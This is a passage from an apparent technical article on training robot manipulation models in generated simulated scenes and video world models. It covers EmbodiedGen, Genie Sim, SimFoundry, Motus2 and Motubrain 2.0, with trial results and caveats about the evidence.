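| 1 generated | 94.3% | 53.2% | 42.7% |
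| 3 generated | 88.7% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 generated | 87.0% | 72.4% | 58.2% |
| 50 generated | 80.5% | 77.9% | 63.3% |

Variety clearly helped the robot in unfamiliar scenes. Success in the practice scenes fell as their number grew, because every run had the same computing budget and the robot made fewer attempts in each scene. The scenes with Hunyuan3D objects offer the fairest comparison between hand-built and generated practice, because neither kind of training used those objects. In those scenes, the robot scored almost 12 points higher after training on three generated scenes than after training on three hand-built ones. But three hand-built scenes are very few, and a team with more time would make more.

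Choi and colleagues then ran 240 trials on a real arm in 12 scenes. The original model succeeded in 26 of 120 trials (21.7 per cent). After training in all 100 generated scenes, it succeeded in 90 of 120 (75 per cent) and fumbled or dropped objects far less often. The training scenes contained no screwdrivers, but the trained model put one in the right place in half its attempts, while the original model never did.

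These results show that skills learned in generated scenes can carry over to a real robot. But Choi and colleagues did not test the model trained on hand-built scenes on the real arm, so it is unclear how much of the real-world gain came from using generated scenes. The task was also limited to picking up and placing objects, partly because EmbodiedGen could not yet reliably make the objects needed for other tasks.

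Unlike HY-World 2.0, EmbodiedGen assembles its scenes from separate objects. *EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version prepares each object. The system can generate the shape with Hunyuan3D or another model. It then closes holes in the mesh and approximates the shape with simple solid blocks, which speeds up collision calculations. A vision-language model estimates the object's size, mass and friction from images of several sides. Because these estimates are based on appearance, a full mug and an empty one that look alike would get the same mass.

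Of the complete scenes the system built for written tasks, 83.3 per cent worked in a simulator without manual changes. The first version of EmbodiedGen made backgrounds by projecting a panorama onto a single mesh, so the camera could not move far from the centre. The second version builds whole houses with separate pieces of furniture. The camera can also move through HY-World 2.0's scenes, but the furniture there is joined to the floor.

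A developer could place EmbodiedGen's objects in a HY-World 2.0 room, if Tencent's licence allows developers to train robots in such scenes.

### Using simulation as a test

Developers also want to know whether a robot that does better in simulation will do better in reality. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compares simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task on Genie Sim, a simulation platform from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot that is unrelated to Google's Genie. The correlation was 0.97. Simulated scores ranged from 0.11 too low to 0.08 too high, with an average error of 0.04. That is accurate enough to tell a good robot controller from a poor one, but not to rank two whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

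To get this accuracy, the benchmark's developers had to match the simulated motors and contacts to measurements of real robots and objects. A HY-World 2.0 scene comes with no physical values to match, so the result is weak evidence of how well a test in such a scene would predict real performance.

*Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) describes a platform in which a language model creates scenes from written instructions. The developers also published a large training dataset, and robots trained on it could do real tasks without practising in the real world first.

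A developer who wants to test a robot in a particular building may prefer to start from a video of the place. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns one video into an interactive copy, then varies the objects, layout and task. WorldMirror 2.0 can also start from a video, but it recovers only geometry and appearance.

### Predicting the result of an action

A robot can also learn to predict the effects of its movements without a 3D scene. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-based world model for robots with human-like hands. The model comes from the research group around Zhu Jun, the Tsinghua professor who founded the Beijing company Shengshu.

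One network does three jobs:

p(A, Z, Y | c) = π(A | c) · p(Z | c, A) · p(Y | c, A, Z).

Here c consists of the instruction, what the robot has recently seen, and its current joint positions. The first factor proposes a short series of movements A. The second predicts the video Z that would follow, and the third estimates Y, how far those movements would advance the task.

At the cabinet, the robot could hook its fingers behind the handle or push against the drawer front. The model predicts a short video of each option. The drawer stays shut in the video of the push, so pushing gets a low score. The robot carries out the better movement, checks the real result and repeats the process from there. Checking after each short movement prevents errors from building up over a long predicted video.

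To teach the model to score progress, Bi and colleagues gave each segment of a successful recording the value

r = Δt/(T − t),

where Δt is the segment's length, t its starting time and T the length of the whole recording. A 2-second segment that starts 6 seconds into a 10-second recording gets 2/4 = 0.5. Segments from failed attempts get negative values. The robot therefore learns which movements to copy only from successful attempts, but it also learns from failures what happens when a grip slips.

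The training data is mostly first-person video of people. Bi and colleagues collected about 130,000 hours of it and added a little over 100 hours of recordings of robots and of people wearing sensor gloves. The robot succeeded in 84 per cent of trials across five real-world tasks, each tried 20 times. It placed a ball and attached an eraser every time, screwed in a light bulb in 90 per cent of trials, and put down a phone correctly in 60 per cent.

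Without the videos of people and the robot data, the same network failed every trial. With the videos alone, it scored 51 per cent. π₀.₅, a successor to the model that Choi and colleagues used, also failed every trial of all five tasks after training on the same demonstrations. This suggests that π₀.₅ was poorly suited to these hands, so the result is weak evidence of how the two models would compare on an ordinary gripper.

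The evidence that predicting before acting helps is weaker. On two of the tasks, the robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials without predictions. Choosing among predicted results raised this to 27, training the robot further on its own predictions raised it to 29, and doing both raised it to 30. Four extra successes in 40 trials could easily be luck. The videos of people contributed much more to the robot's skill than its predictions did.

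Touch sensors in the hands also raised success from 60 to 72.5 per cent on two delicate tasks, pulling out a paper cup and tearing paper. Video cannot directly show how firmly a finger is pressing, which matters when a drawer is stiff.

机器之心 notes that the tests of Motus2 cover only particular robots and tasks, and that safe control and long-term memory remain open problems.

### Motubrain 2.0 and open weights

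Shengshu released Motubrain 2.0 on 25 November 2026. According to 科技日报, a robot using it can watch a video of a person doing a task and then try the task without retraining. Developers would then not have to record demonstrations for every new kind of cabinet. But the newspaper gives no success rates, so Motus2 remains better documented.

Bi and colleagues don't list a release of open weights among their paper's contributions, and 科技日报 mentions no licence for Motubrain 2.0, so neither model has a confirmed open-weights release. Huawei Cloud's robot model is easier for outsiders to work with because it came with code for adapting it. Horizon Robotics has put the code for EmbodiedGen online, along with more than 4,000 prepared objects.

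Even with open weights, moving a model from one robot to another is hard. Ren Guanghui, who directs AI algorithms at AgiBot, says the industry has no standard for which senses a world model should include or how to align their data, according to 科技日报. A model trained with touch sensors may be of limited use on a robot that has only a camera.

### A physics engine for contact, a video model for the rest

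A physics simulator gives the same result for the same movement and tracks exactly how far a drawer has opened. But someone has to supply every mass and joint, and tearing paper or folding a shirt is hard to calculate. A video model can learn how paper tears and fabric folds from recordings, but it can also predict that a drawer opens when the real one would jam, and that prediction will look as convincing as a correct one.

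*NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) argues for combining a simulator, which calculates contacts and movements, with a generative model such as Nvidia's Cosmos, which makes the pictures more varied and realistic. Nvidia sells hardware for both, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but splitting the work this way is sensible. 飞捷科思, a Shanghai company, took the same approach in July with its Fysiverse system. Its founder, Zhang Lihua, expects the different kinds of world model to coexist for now and eventually merge, according to 科技日报.

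HY-World 2.0 could supply the surroundings in such a system. The developer would put a cabinet with a working drawer into the generated room, and the simulator would calculate how the drawer moves when the robot pulls it. The same set-up could test a model like Motus2. If the model's predicted video shows the drawer 20 centimetres open but the simulated joint has moved only 5, the developer has found a mistake in the prediction before the robot touches real furniture.
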